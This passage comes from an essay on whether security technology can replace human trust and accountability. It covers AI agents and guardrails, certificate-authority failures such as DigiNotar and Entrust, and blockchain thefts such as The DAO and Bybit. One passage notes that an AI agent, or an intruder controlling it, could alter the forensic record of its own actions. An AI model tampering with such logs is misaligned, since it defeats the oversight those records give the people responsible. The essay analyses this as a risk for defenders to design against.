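In *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), Josiah Dykstra, a security researcher at the defence contractor RTX, argues for the third premise. He acknowledges that people have always relied on colleagues and suppliers whose work they don't fully understand. But he says relying on an AI agent is different, because a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned, testify and face penalties. Contracts, professional licences and the law make people responsible by default, but no one is responsible for an agent's approval unless somebody has designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility.

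Dykstra adds that organisations adapted their meetings, sign-offs and audits to the pace of human work, and agents produce far more than these can handle. People also tend to say when they are unsure, and their colleagues learn to recognise the signs of doubt. AI systems write almost as fluently when they lack good grounds for a claim as when they have them. He acknowledges that human delegates carry risks too, such as corrupt insiders and groups in which nobody takes responsibility.

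A defender of engineering could reply that customers often want their money back more than they want an explanation. A company could place a deposit with a third party, and software could pay the customer automatically whenever the service failed. This would often work better than an apology and faster than going to court. A deposit also gives the company a reason to prevent failures.

Such a scheme supplies consequences, which are an important part of accountability. But the company has to provide the deposit, so the liability is still the company's and not the software's. Someone also has to decide whether a failure has occurred when the two sides disagree. And the customer does not learn from a payment why the service failed or whether it will fail again. The premise therefore holds, but a mechanism can do a good deal to help people hold one another to account.

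The premise may depend on current law. A legislature could allow an AI agent to own property and be sued, as companies can. But people still answer for a company, because its directors explain its conduct and may lose their jobs over it. Schneier complains that countries writing AI laws aim them at the AI systems rather than the people and corporations behind them.

Naming a responsible person does not fully solve the problem. In one of Dykstra's examples, an AI agent finds a security flaw, writes a repair and sends it to a human reviewer for approval. The reviewer may approve it without understanding it, because the explanation sounds plausible and more repairs are waiting. The reviewer is then formally responsible for the repair but could say little about why it was safe. To avoid this, Dykstra proposes several conditions, including that somebody state what remains unknown and that the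 evidence be open to inspection. Software can help meet all of them, but the reviewer still needs the time and authority to refuse.

### Replacing personal trust at scale

Schneier's account of social trust seems at first to contradict the argument. He observes that people once needed a personal relationship with a banker to get a loan. Now an algorithm decides, and borrowers have many more lenders to choose from. If technology and law have already replaced personal relationships as the basis of trust for loans, taxis and parcels, vendors could reasonably hope to do the same for AI.

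Borrowers no longer need to be on good terms with a banker, which was a gain for anyone the banker disliked. But they now depend on the lender to use accurate data and on regulators to notice if the algorithm treats some groups unfairly. Schneier expects companies to underinvest in security that protects other people's interests, and he looks to governments for the underlying mechanisms, such as contract law and safety codes. His account shows that technology can sometimes replace personal trust, but it doesn't support vendors who offer technology without the law.

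Pizio and Spencer, in *The volatility of trust*, discuss two computer security models that they call "post-trust". In the Zero Trust model that Google developed, a company checks every request for access, even from people inside its own network. The Tor Project pioneered the other model, Distributed Trust. Its software sends a user's internet traffic through a series of relays run by different people, so that no single relay can link the user to the website they are visiting.

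Neither model entirely removes the need for trust. A company that adopts Zero Trust still depends on the system that checks requests and on the staff who write its rules. A Tor user no longer has to trust any one relay operator, but is exposed if the operators at both ends of the route work together. Tor users are still much harder to betray than customers of a single company that sees all their traffic. When engineers cannot remove the need for trust, the best they can do may be to spread it over several parties who are unlikely to cooperate.

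### Trust as a weakness to minimise

Nissenbaum worries that too much security will drive out trust, whereas Singer and Bishop want less trust in computer systems. They argue that "trust relationships are the root of vulnerabilities" and criticise standard methods of assessing risk for leaving those relationships out. By their definition, Anna trusts Bill if she relies on him and cannot, or chooses not to, monitor or control whether he meets her expectations.

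This definition of trust covers many faults that security specialists would usually call bugs, such as a program that relies on users to type only valid input, or a firewall that relies on nobody forging a network address. A company that follows Singer and Bishop's method first lists everything it relies on. It then adds controls and monitoring where it finds the reliance unacceptable, and records what remains as accepted risk. Singer and Bishop believe this will reveal dangers that a search for known flaws would miss, especially flaws in how people have arranged a system or an organisation.

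Singer and Bishop do not dispute that some trust always remains. They say that controls and monitoring spread reliance across more components, and that usually nobody checks the controls. In Thompson's example, they say, programmers had to rely on the compiler because they needed one and could not verify it. Their paper therefore supports the critics' conclusion, though Singer and Bishop regard the remaining trust as a drawback.

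Singer and Bishop disagree with Nissenbaum less than their papers' titles suggest. They distinguish what they call trust from social trust, which they say depends on such things as reputation and personal relationships, and they warn readers not to mix the two. A company can minimise unmonitored reliance on software without making anyone feel suspected. The two positions conflict when the unmonitored component is a person, because if Bill is an employee, "controls to monitor or reduce trust" means watching him.

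Flechais, Riegelsberger and Sasse wrote *Divide and Conquer* (2005) about designing secure systems that include people. They point out that much of what security engineers call trust is what social scientists would call assurance. They want designers to treat the two as separate tools and decide for each task whether to check the people doing it or to trust them. They argue that well-placed trust can also benefit an organisation's culture and performance.

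A payments department might require two signatures for every transfer above £10,000, since the loss could be large and the check takes a minute. The same department might trust its staff to report strange requests from senior managers, because no rule could describe them all and staff who feel watched may keep quiet. Dividing the work this way seems more useful to a designer than a general policy of increasing or minimising trust. The designer has to judge which tasks suit checks and which suit trust, and the answer depends partly on whether checking people makes them behave worse.

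### Whether controls weaken trust

Some critics also claim that controls damage existing trust. The three-premise argument does not depend on this claim.

Nissenbaum gives a conceptual reason and an empirical reason why trust cannot be fully engineered. The conceptual reason follows from what trust means. Someone who faces a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe, but does not trust the psychopath. But if the shackles keep people safe, it may not matter that what they feel is properly called "assurance" rather than trust.

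Nissenbaum's empirical reason has more practical importance. People learn whom to trust by taking small risks and seeing how others behave. If controls make bad behaviour impossible, nobody can show that they would behave well without them. She also cites a review by the psychologist Roderick Kramer, who reported evidence that surveillance can reduce people's own motivation to do what it is meant to ensure. She prefers the approach of a café whose small sign asks customers to be considerate of people waiting for tables at busy times. Because the customers have a choice, they can show that they deserve the café's trust.

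In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested the effect of control in a two-player laboratory game. One player, the "agent", starts with 120 units of money and decides how many to give up. The other, the "principal", receives two units for each one the agent gives up. An agent who cares only about money will give nothing. Before the agent decides, the principal can either leave the choice free or impose a minimum, which the researchers set at 5, 10 or 20 units for different groups of players.

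A purely selfish principal facing purely selfish agents should always impose the minimum. In the experiment, doing so tended to backfire.

| Minimum available | Average given when left free | Average given when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 units | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 units | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Control cut the average contribution by half when the minimum was 5, but made little difference when it was 20, because the higher minimum made up for most of the lost goodwill. Most agents who reacted badly said they took the decision to control them as a sign of distrust. Weak control was therefore the worst choice for the principal, since it offended agents without securing much from them.

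Later attempts to repeat the experiment found a smaller effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007), subtitled "an unsuccessful replication study", repeated the version with the 10-unit minimum. A larger project, *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2025, first published in 2012), ran four repetitions of the low and medium versions with 476 participants. It largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these were usually too small to undermine the benefit of imposing a minimum. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

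These findings are compatible because control raises the average by forcing selfish agents to give more, and lowers it by leading some generous agents to give less. Imagine ten agents who are free to choose what they give. Four would give nothing and six would give 40 units, for an average of 24. A minimum of 10 raises the four selfish agents to 10 units each. If the six generous agents respond by cutting their gifts to 30, the average falls to 22. If they cut them only to 35, it rises to 25. The hidden cost exists in both cases, but the principal loses by imposing control only in the first. A modest difference between groups of students could reverse the result.

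The negative effect of control also depends on how the control is imposed. In a version of the game where the players had an informal agreement, the effect disappeared when the minimum applied to both players instead of only the agent. This fits the agents' own explanation, since a rule that applies to everyone is less insulting.

This kind of game differs greatly from most uses of AI security products. The players were strangers, and the agent was asked for a gift. A bank that screens incoming calls for cloned voices is not showing distrust of its own staff, and few honest callers will know about the screening. The experiments are more relevant to software that records what employees type into an AI model or holds their messages for approval, because the company is then monitoring people whose goodwill it needs, for example so that they report their own mistakes. The results give the company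 a reason to avoid intrusive controls that catch little, and to apply the rules to managers as well. They do not show that monitoring generally does more harm than good.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

People who say that technology cannot solve problems of trust may mean that security products are useless against such problems, or only that they are never sufficient. Critics sometimes give evidence that the products are insufficient and write as if they had shown them to be useless.

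The strong thesis is false. End-to-end encryption prevents a dishonest carrier from reading messages. Requiring two signatures on a payment means a corrupt clerk needs an accomplice. In both cases the problem is one of trust rather than a technical fault, because someone might want to betray the people who rely on them. The mechanism removes or reduces their opportunity to do so. Even a product that cannot prevent a betrayal may record it well enough for a court to act.

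The weak thesis is much better supported, and its support doesn't depend on the disputed experiments about control. Anyone who uses a mechanism still depends on the people who built, run or checked it. Fixed rules don't catch people who act in bad faith without breaking them, and an AI system that uses judgement is one more thing to rely on. When the mechanism fails, a person or organisation has to explain the failure and pay for the damage.

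A mechanism can, however, be sufficient for a narrow purpose. Encryption, for example, is sufficient in practice when the only worry is that the carrier will read a message. A mechanism can't remove every way the people involved could let one another down, but a buyer with one narrow worry may reasonably ignore the rest.

The weak thesis is also little help in deciding what to buy. A lock, a contract and an honest employee are each insufficient alone, and most shopkeepers want all three. The thesis does count against Hanspal's claim that there is no trust without proof, because any proof has to come from someone its users have not fully checked. A buyer can accept this and still gain a great deal from the product if the people behind the proof are easier to check, or to hold to account, than those the buyer relied on before.

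## Web certificates and blockchains as earlier attempts to replace trust

Companies sold proof as a substitute for trust long before there were AI models to protect. Web browsers have checked digital certificates since the mid-1990s, and public blockchains have recorded payments without a bank since 2009. Both have been in use long enough to show whom their users still had to rely on and who bore the losses when something went wrong.

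### How a certificate authority vouches for a website

When someone types a bank's address into a browser, the request passes through strangers' equipment, such as a café's Wi-Fi router. Encryption can stop those strangers from reading the traffic, but only if the browser has set it up with the bank and not an impostor. The browser may never have connected to the bank before, so it has to rely on someone else to identify the bank's public key.

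A certificate authority is an organisation that does this, in five steps:

1. The bank creates a pair of keys. It keeps the secret key on its own server and sends the public key to an authority.
2. The authority checks that the sender controls the bank's web address, for example by asking for a particular code to appear on the site. For some certificates it also checks company records.
3. The authority writes a certificate that pairs the address with the public key, adds an expiry date and signs it.
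4. When a customer visits, the bank's server sends the certificate and uses its secret key to prove that the certificate is its own.
5. The browser checks the address, the date and the signature. It accepts the signature only if it can trace it to an authority on a list that came with the browser or the operating system.

Customers can therefore send a card number to a shop they have never heard of, and nobody in between can read it. However, any authority on the list can normally vouch for any website, so a bank's customers are exposed to the least careful one, even if the bank chose its own authority with great care.

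### The case against certificates in 2000

Vendors of public-key infrastructure (PKI), the general name for certificate systems, used to say that online commerce could not flourish without their products. Ellison and Schneier (2000), in *Ten Risks of PKI*, replied that it was already flourishing and that websites took orders from customers who had no certificates. They thought vendors had oversold the technology as an answer to many security problems.

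Some of Ellison and Schneier's objections concerned the word "trusted". Cryptographers call an authority trusted if it guards its own keys well, but that does not establish whether anyone should accept its certificate for a million-dollar order. In the policy documents that Ellison and Schneier had read, the authorities disclaimed all liability. The authorities were also not experts on the contents of their certificates, because they only repeated web addresses and company names that other organisations had assigned or registered.

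They also asked who would pay for a theft. A credit card customer could dispute a charge made by phone or post, and the merchant then had to prove that the customer had made it. Under laws that vendors had lobbied for in Utah, Washington and elsewhere, the owner of a certified signing key was responsible for whatever anyone did with it, even if a virus had done the signing. The technology could thus move a loss from a company to a customer without making the loss less likely.

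Many of these criticisms still apply. A fraudster can get a valid certificate for a web address that looks like a bank's, because the certificate confirms the address, not its owner's honesty. But web certificates have been very successful at the narrower job of connecting a browser privately to the right address, and most web traffic now depends on them.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, whose job is to vouch for documents. Some of its certificates supported electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones, and Dutch government services used others. In the summer of 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue certificates for websites whose owners had not asked for them.

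*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports an investigation of the break-in at DigiNotar, carried out for the company and the Dutch government. The intruder entered the network on 17 June and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem, but it had missed a certificate for Google's websites. Someone posted that certificate publicly on 28 August, seven weeks after the intruder issued the first false one.

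For weeks, an attacker had been using a fraudulent web certificate to impersonate Google, almost entirely to people in Iran. Investigators identified 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them Iranian. The number of people affected is less certain because people can share an address or use more than one. The attacker may have read their messages and collected their passwords.

The victims' browsers had worked as designed. DigiNotar was on the list and its signature was genuine, so the browsers accepted the certificate. The victims had not chosen DigiNotar, and probably few of them had heard of it.

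The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had tampered with them. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected systems, and browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers. The company went bankrupt that September, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Its customers had to replace their certificates. The bankruptcy did not compensate the people in Iran who had lost their privacy, possibly to someone dangerous.

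### Public logs and the expulsion of Entrust

Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency in response to failures of this kind. Before an authority issues a certificate, it submits the details to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to publish the entry, typically within a day. Chrome and some other browsers reject new certificates that lack these promises. Each log also publishes a fingerprint computed from all its entries, which lets outsiders check that the operator has not altered or deleted any.

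The owner of a website can watch the logs for certificates in the site's name. If such logs had existed in July 2011, Google could have discovered the false certificate within a day or two. But the logs do not prevent an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help a small shop only if somebody watches them for it.

Someone also has to act on what the logs reveal. Browser makers do this, because they decide which authorities stay on their lists. In June 2024 Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a large authority. Google did not allege a break-in. It cited six years of compliance failures, promises of improvement that Entrust had not kept, and a lack of measurable progress. When an authority issues a faulty certificate, it must explain what happened and revoke the certificate, as Nelson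 and Rowley (2024) write in *The Entrust distrust*. (They wrote for DigiCert, Hanspal's employer, which competes with Entrust.)

Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. This is compatible with Google's account, because Google expelled Entrust for how it had handled its mistakes, whether or not they had hurt anyone.

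Entrust's expulsion was much less disruptive than DigiNotar's. Certificates issued before the cut-off in November 2024 continued to work until they expired, which gave website owners time to move to another authority. Chrome identified these certificates by their log timestamps, which Entrust could not backdate because the log operators had signed them.

Bovens's definition of accountability fits the episode well. Entrust had to explain its conduct in public incident reports, and Google judged the explanations and imposed a penalty. The repair made it easier to catch and punish a bad authority, but users still depend on the remaining authorities to check applicants properly. They also depend on Google, which runs its own certificate authority, to judge fairly. A company can overrule Google by adding Entrust back on its own computers, but most people will never look at the list of trusted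 authorities.

### How a blockchain prevents double spending

Web certificates rely on particular organisations to vouch for websites. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted to do without them. Nakamoto's 2008 paper proposed "a system for electronic transactions without relying on trust". Schneier (2019) quotes this line to dispute it in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*.

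The difficulty with digital money is that people can copy it. Suppose Alice has one coin. She signs a message that pays it to Bob and another that pays the same coin to Carol. Both signatures are genuine. A bank would prevent this by keeping the accounts and refusing the second payment. Bitcoin uses a ledger that everyone can read and many computers keep:

1. Alice broadcasts her payment to the network. Computers that hold copies of the ledger check her signature and check that she has not already spent the coin.
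2. Some participants, called miners, collect valid payments into a block. Each block includes the fingerprint of the block before it, so the blocks form a chain.
3. The miners compete to solve a puzzle. Each of them keeps changing a number in its block until the block's own fingerprint falls below a target. The only way to do this is by trial and error, and the network takes about ten minutes on average.
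4. The winner broadcasts the block and receives newly created coins. The other computers check it and add it to their copies. If it contained both of Alice's payments, they would reject it and the miner would earn nothing.
5. If two valid blocks compete, miners continue from the chain that took the most work to build.

If the payment to Bob enters the ledger first, the network will reject the one to Carol. Alice could still try to cheat Bob by building a rival chain that leaves out his payment, but her chain would have to overtake the existing one. Suppose she controls a share *q* of the computing power and honest miners control the rest, *p* = 1 − *q*. If *q* is smaller than *p*, her chance of ever making up a deficit of *z* blocks is (*q*/*p*)^*z*. With a tenth of the power and six blocks to make up, her chance is (1/9)^6, or about one in 530,000. With more than half the power, she would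 eventually succeed.

The protection therefore fails if miners who control most of the computing power work together to cheat. *Blockchain as a confidence machine* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2020) reports that in September 2019 the three largest mining pools had nearly half of Bitcoin's computing power. It also describes how the largest pools acted together in 2013, when two versions of the Bitcoin software disagreed and the ledger split in two. The pools agreed to return to the older version, which made its branch the accepted one. They used their combined power to repair the system, but they could have used it for other purposes.

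Even so, Bitcoin did something new by letting strangers pay one another without asking a bank to open an account or approve the payment. De Filippi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had ever hacked its protocol.

### Schneier's case against blockchains

Schneier accepts that Bitcoin removes some intermediaries and that its users don't need to know any of the miners. He argues that users must instead rely on the cryptography, the software and the network. Most also need a wallet (a program or device that holds their secret keys) and an exchange (a company that trades cryptocurrency and often stores it for customers). A few wallets and exchanges dominate, so ordinary users' dealings are much more centralised than the ledger.

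Schneier argues that when something goes wrong with a blockchain system, "there is no recourse". A user can lose everything if thieves break into an exchange, a program has a bug, or the user forgets a password. Banks can reverse a payment, but Bitcoin payments are final by design. Schneier says that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak lost $70,000 in bitcoin to a scam because he forgot this difference.

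Schneier also argues that a blockchain needs people in charge. Its users will sometimes want to change the rules or override a result, and the rules do not determine who decides. The two largest disputes over stolen ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, support his argument, but they also show that victims sometimes do have recourse.

### The DAO and the decision to reverse a theft

The DAO, launched on Ethereum in 2016, was an investment fund without a manager. It ran on a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that moves money automatically when its conditions are met. Investors would vote on projects, and the program would pay for them. By 28 May they had put in about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, according to Brave New Coin's *SEC looks into token sales; ICOs subject to US security laws*. People had already begun to worry about flaws in the code, and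 on 17 June someone exploited one to divert 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

The program had run as written, and nobody had forged a signature or broken into the ledger. Anyone who took the promise of rule by code literally had to accept that the ether now belonged to the thief, but most investors did not accept this. The DAO's rules prevented the thief from spending the ether for several weeks, which left time for an argument. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that no single body, including the Foundation, could decide whether to fork, and that the developers would turn to the community.

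The developers prepared a hard fork, a change to the rules that older versions of the software do not accept. Everyone who runs the software chooses whether to install the new version. If some refuse, the ledger splits into two that share the same history up to the fork. On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which The DAO's investors could withdraw their money. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Ethereum's creator, Vitalik Buterin, called this an "irregular state change" and reported that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new ledger.

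About 10% of the community rejected the fork, according to Crypto Valley Journal. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still had the stolen currency. Fortune (2016) reported complaints that some influential people who had lobbied for the reversal had their own money in The DAO. A judge with money at stake in a case would normally have to withdraw, but Ethereum had no judge and no such rule.

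The investors could recover their money, so Schneier's claim that victims have no recourse is too sweeping. But they recovered it through a political campaign, which gave later victims no right to the same treatment. Others had relied on the promise that nobody could change the ledger, and for them the reversal was a breach of trust.

### Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole ether worth between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion from Bybit, a Dubai-based exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

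Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that required several senior employees to approve each transfer. The signers' screens showed what looked like a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own wallets, but approving it would sign away control of the wallet that held the ether. They approved it without checking the full details on the device that held their keys, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

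The signatures were genuine, and the blockchain carried out the instruction correctly. The thieves had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe, Bybit's wallet supplier, and then altered the screen to show the signers false information. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) reported that outside investigators had found no flaw in the wallet's smart contracts. Requiring several signatures can stop a lone dishonest employee, but it protects much less against a deception that reaches every signer through the same software.

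Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) groups the Bybit theft with those at WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million), where attackers also targeted people and procedures rather than code. An account quoted in Schneier's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* calls the human element "the weakest link". This puts too much blame on the signers. They should have checked more carefully, but their tools should also have made it easy to read what they were signing, and Safe has promised to work on this. Better engineering could prevent many such deceptions.

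Bybit stored its customers' ether together in one wallet, so they would have shared the loss if the company had failed. They had no deposit insurance, whereas US banks' customers are insured for up to $250,000. Communications of the ACM quotes a finance writer who expected many victims to suffer significant losses, but Lim's *Bybit Said it Closed $1.5B Gap Left After Largest Crypto Exploit* reports that the company replaced the ether through loans, large deposits and purchases, and that an audit confirmed it again held all its customers' assets. The audit is better evidence than the writer's prediction, so Bybit itself probably bore most of the loss.

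Its customers were fortunate that it could borrow so much. Ethereum's users did not reverse this theft. Doing so would have been harder than in 2016, because the thieves soon spread the money over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. The FBI asked exchanges and other private companies to block the stolen funds, relying on the kind of intermediary that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

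Customers can avoid depending on an exchange by holding their own keys, but then they bear the loss if they mislay the keys. Financial institutions have tended to keep a record-keeper in charge instead, presumably because their customers expect mistakes to be reversible. According to S&P Global's *Digital Assets Brief* (2025), when these institutions issue assets on a blockchain, they often keep the power to freeze or cancel them after a theft, and must maintain back-up records of who owns what.

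### Blockchain as a "confidence machine"

The best defence of blockchains does not rely on the claim that they work without trust. De Filippi and colleagues call the word "trustless" largely misleading and suggest "confidence machine" instead. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished trust from confidence. Trust means knowingly accepting a risk when one could choose otherwise, as when someone buys a used car on the seller's word. If the car breaks down, the buyers partly blame themselves. Confidence means expecting a system to work without considering the alternatives.

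On this account, blockchains reduce the need for trust by giving people reasons to be confident in the system. Anyone can inspect Bitcoin's code and check each payment against a copy of the ledger. Miners earn money by following the rules, and the work is spread among enough of them that no single miner has much influence. A user can therefore predict how the system will behave without knowing the people who run it.

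Confidence is close to what other writers call assurance, but it is a state of mind and can exceed the checks that support it. Bybit's signers, for example, were confident in their screens. People who see no risk have no reason to watch for signs of betrayal, as they might if they knew they were taking a risk on someone.

De Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to trust the large mining pools and exchanges, the core developers, the other holders of the currency, and regulators. In a later article, *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025), they conclude that such technologies shift the problem of trust without resolving it. They and Schneier thus agree about most of the facts but disagree about whether shifting trust in this way is worthwhile. Schneier thinks that a blockchain is often much worse than what it replaces, and that every application he has examined could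 have had the same security without one. De Filippi and colleagues see value in users depending less on any single party.

Whether a blockchain is the better choice depends on whom the user would otherwise have to rely on. A dissident whose government freezes its opponents' bank accounts may reasonably prefer to rely on many distant miners. Someone with an insured account at a well-regulated bank would give up protection against theft and error in return for independence they may never need.

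### What carries over to AI security products

The sales claims are similar. A messaging company once told Schneier it had "eliminated the need for Trust" by using a blockchain, and Hanspal writes that without proof, trust does not exist. Both treat verification as all that trust involves. But exaggerated claims are weak evidence that a product will fail, since vendors also oversold certificates in 2000. It is more useful for a buyer to ask which narrower claim the product can support.

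Content Credentials, like web certificates, depend on a list of certificate authorities. If an intruder gained control of one listed authority, as happened at DigiNotar, they could give a fake photograph a valid credential in a newspaper's name. C2PA would then need a way to discover the false certificate and would have to be willing to expel a careless authority. The web had certificates for well over a decade before it had public logs to help detect false ones.

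DigiNotar's problem also applies to the forensic records that Hanspal wants companies to keep of their AI agents' actions. If an agent, or an intruder who has taken it over, can alter the record, a clean record proves very little. A possible remedy, borrowed from Certificate Transparency, is for several outside parties to hold copies that the company cannot secretly change.

Bybit offers a more direct test, because the exchange already used an AI system to look for suspicious withdrawals, and the system did not stop the theft. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told Communications of the ACM that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transfer can look normal if an attacker has gained privileged access by deception. Bybit had probably not designed its system to watch the supplier's computers or the signers' screens, so the failure came more from the system's limited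 scope than from a malfunction. This is only one case, but it illustrates how a detector can repeat the mistake of the people who approve a transaction, because their approval makes it look legitimate.

### What does not carry over

Guardrails are meant to solve a narrower problem than Bitcoin was. Nakamoto wanted payments to work without trusted institutions, and it is hard to say what measurement would show that anyone had succeeded. Testers can measure how many forbidden requests get through, and how long an attacker needs, with and without a guardrail. If they try equally hard against each version, the developer can tell whether this month's version is better than last month's.

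A developer can also repair a guardrail more easily than a blockchain program. The DAO's investors could watch the theft but could not simply correct the program, and the reversal took 33 days and split the community. The company that runs an AI model can retrain a classifier or block a newly discovered jailbreak without asking anyone's permission. However, this flexibility makes customers depend on whoever controls the updates. Bybit's signers, for example, saw a false screen because thieves had gained the ability to change the supplier's software.

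A company that puts a guardrail around its own model also remains in charge of it, so customers and regulators know whom to question, even if they do not always get a good answer. After the theft from The DAO, by contrast, Ethereum's developers could argue with some justification that no single body was entitled to decide what to do. In this respect a guardrail is more like a certificate authority than a blockchain. The history of certificates gives some reason for optimism, because outsiders learned to inspect the authorities' work and punish the worst of them.

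### Whether failed technologies are a fair sample

DigiNotar, The DAO and Bybit are famous because they failed. Critics who choose examples this way will find plenty of failures whether one security technology in ten disappoints its users or nine in ten do, so a buyer can't use these cases to estimate how likely a new product is to work. A fair sample would also include chips in payment cards, which made counterfeit cards much harder to use in shops, and end-to-end encryption, which stops the companies that carry messages from reading them.

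The selection of examples is less of a problem for the claim that trust moves elsewhere, because web certificates succeeded and still support it. They have protected an enormous number of connections, yet their users depend on certificate authorities, log operators and browser makers. Refuting the claim would require a technology that left its users relying on nobody. The designers of public blockchains tried hardest to build one, but their users still rely on other people.

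A fair comparison would also include the failures of whatever the technology replaced. Banks have lost their customers' money too. Without certificates, a browser would have no practical way to tell an unfamiliar bank from an impostor. DigiNotar exposed perhaps 300,000 people to a spy who could pose as Google, but without certificates, anyone who controlled a network between a user and Google could have done the same.

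## Why security products promise more than they deliver

Vendors oversold web certificates and blockchains, and some AI security vendors now make similar claims. Economists have shown that a market can fill with poor products when buyers cannot tell which ones work, even if sellers are not unusually dishonest. Dishonesty may still explain part of the overselling.

### When buyers cannot judge quality

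*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes a used car market in which owners know from driving a car whether it is a lemon, or bad car, but buyers cannot tell by looking at it. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) gives an example with 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 lemons worth $1,000 each. Nobody with a good car would sell it for the average value of $1,500, so the price falls to about $1,000 and only lemons are sold.

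Suppose that buyers value an effective guardrail at 100 and an ineffective one at 20, perhaps because it still satisfies an auditor. Half of the guardrails on sale are effective, but buyers don't know which, so they will pay the average of 60. If an effective guardrail costs 70 to make, its maker loses 10 on every sale and leaves the market. Buyers then realise that only ineffective guardrails remain, and the price drops to 20. Buyers can no longer get an effective guardrail, even though they value it at 30 more than it costs to make.

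The result depends on how common the bad products are. If a share *p* of the guardrails is effective, buyers will pay 20 + 80*p*, which covers the cost of 70 only when *p* is at least 62.5%. The market can therefore survive with some bad products, but if they make up more than 37.5% of the total, sellers of good products can't cover their costs and leave.

*How Security Companies Sucker Us With Lemons* (Schneier, 2007) applied the lemons theory to encrypted USB drives. Several companies sold drives with the same encryption algorithms and the same security claims. Despite decades of work in cryptography, Schneier could not tell whether the drive one manufacturer had sent him was better than its rivals, and he concluded that most customers would have no chance of telling.

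Akerlof expected markets where buyers can't judge quality to develop remedies, including guarantees, brand names and certification. The maker of an effective guardrail could promise a refund if it failed, which would cost the maker of an ineffective one far more. But the buyer and seller would have to agree on what counts as a failure, and security vendors have often preferred disclaimers to guarantees.

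One objection, from a mailing-list discussion titled *interesting paper on the economics of security*, is that security products are not much like used cars, because each used car is unique, while thousands of customers buy the same software and can learn about it in advance. This is a fair point about features, price and ease of use. A reviewer can report which file types a guardrail scans, but will find it much harder to tell whether the guardrail would stop a determined attacker next year.

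### When sellers cannot judge it either

The lemons theory assumes that sellers know what they are selling. Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argues that in security they usually don't. In his example, an owner can kick a gate to see if it holds, but can only check that a burglar alarm beeps, not that it reduces burglaries. Testing the alarm by pretending to be a burglar proves little, and a hired burglar might be incompetent, dishonest or unlike the one who eventually comes. Real burglars also look for gaps the test missed.

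Grigg uses a formula to show what a buyer would need to know. If an attack costs *C* and has probability *p*, the expected loss is *Cp*. A product that cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s* is worth *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*). Suppose a breach would cost a company £1 million and has a 2% chance of happening each year, for an expected loss of £20,000. A vendor says its product halves the chance of a breach and reduces the cost by a fifth, which would make it worth £12,000 a year. If it does reduce the cost by a fifth but cuts the chance by only 5%, it is worth £4,800. At a price of £8,000 a year, the product would be worth buying in the first case but not in the second.

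The company will not quickly learn from experience whether the product works. Over five years, it has about a 90% chance of avoiding a breach without the product and about a 95% chance if the product does everything the vendor says, so most buyers will be satisfied whether or not it works. The vendor sees more customers, but it does not see the attackers who would have come anyway or those who got in unnoticed.

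Grigg calls goods that neither the buyer nor the seller can judge "silver bullets". He distinguishes them from lemons, where only the seller knows the quality, and from what he calls "limes", where only the buyer has the important information. Insurance is his example of a lime, because customers may know their own risks better than the insurer.

He admits that his evidence about sellers is anecdotal. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) describes a survey commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies gave their security controls the same rating for effectiveness, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. The survey is good evidence that buyers cannot judge quality, but it does not show whether sellers can.

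Each of the two theories seems to fit AI guardrails in part. A vendor can pay skilled people to attack its product and keep the results private, so it can know more than its customers about how the product performs today. But neither the vendor nor its customers know what attackers will try next year.

When buyers cannot choose products by how well they work, Grigg thinks they choose them to avoid blame. Suppose three banks each use a different security product. If thieves break into one, the other two can reassure their customers that they use products the first bank lacked. To protect itself from this, each bank buys all three. No bank then wants to be the first to drop one, even if experts criticise it, and a better product has to win over the whole group. People come to call the set "best practices". On this account, a manager who buys a doubtful guardrail because every competitor has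 one is behaving rationally, but the purchase is little evidence of how well the guardrail works.

Grigg's remedies include making companies share what they know. He credits a California law that forced companies to notify people whose identity data they had lost. After the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large breach in February 2005, many other breaches became public within a month. Grigg thinks such breaches were already common and that companies had concealed them.

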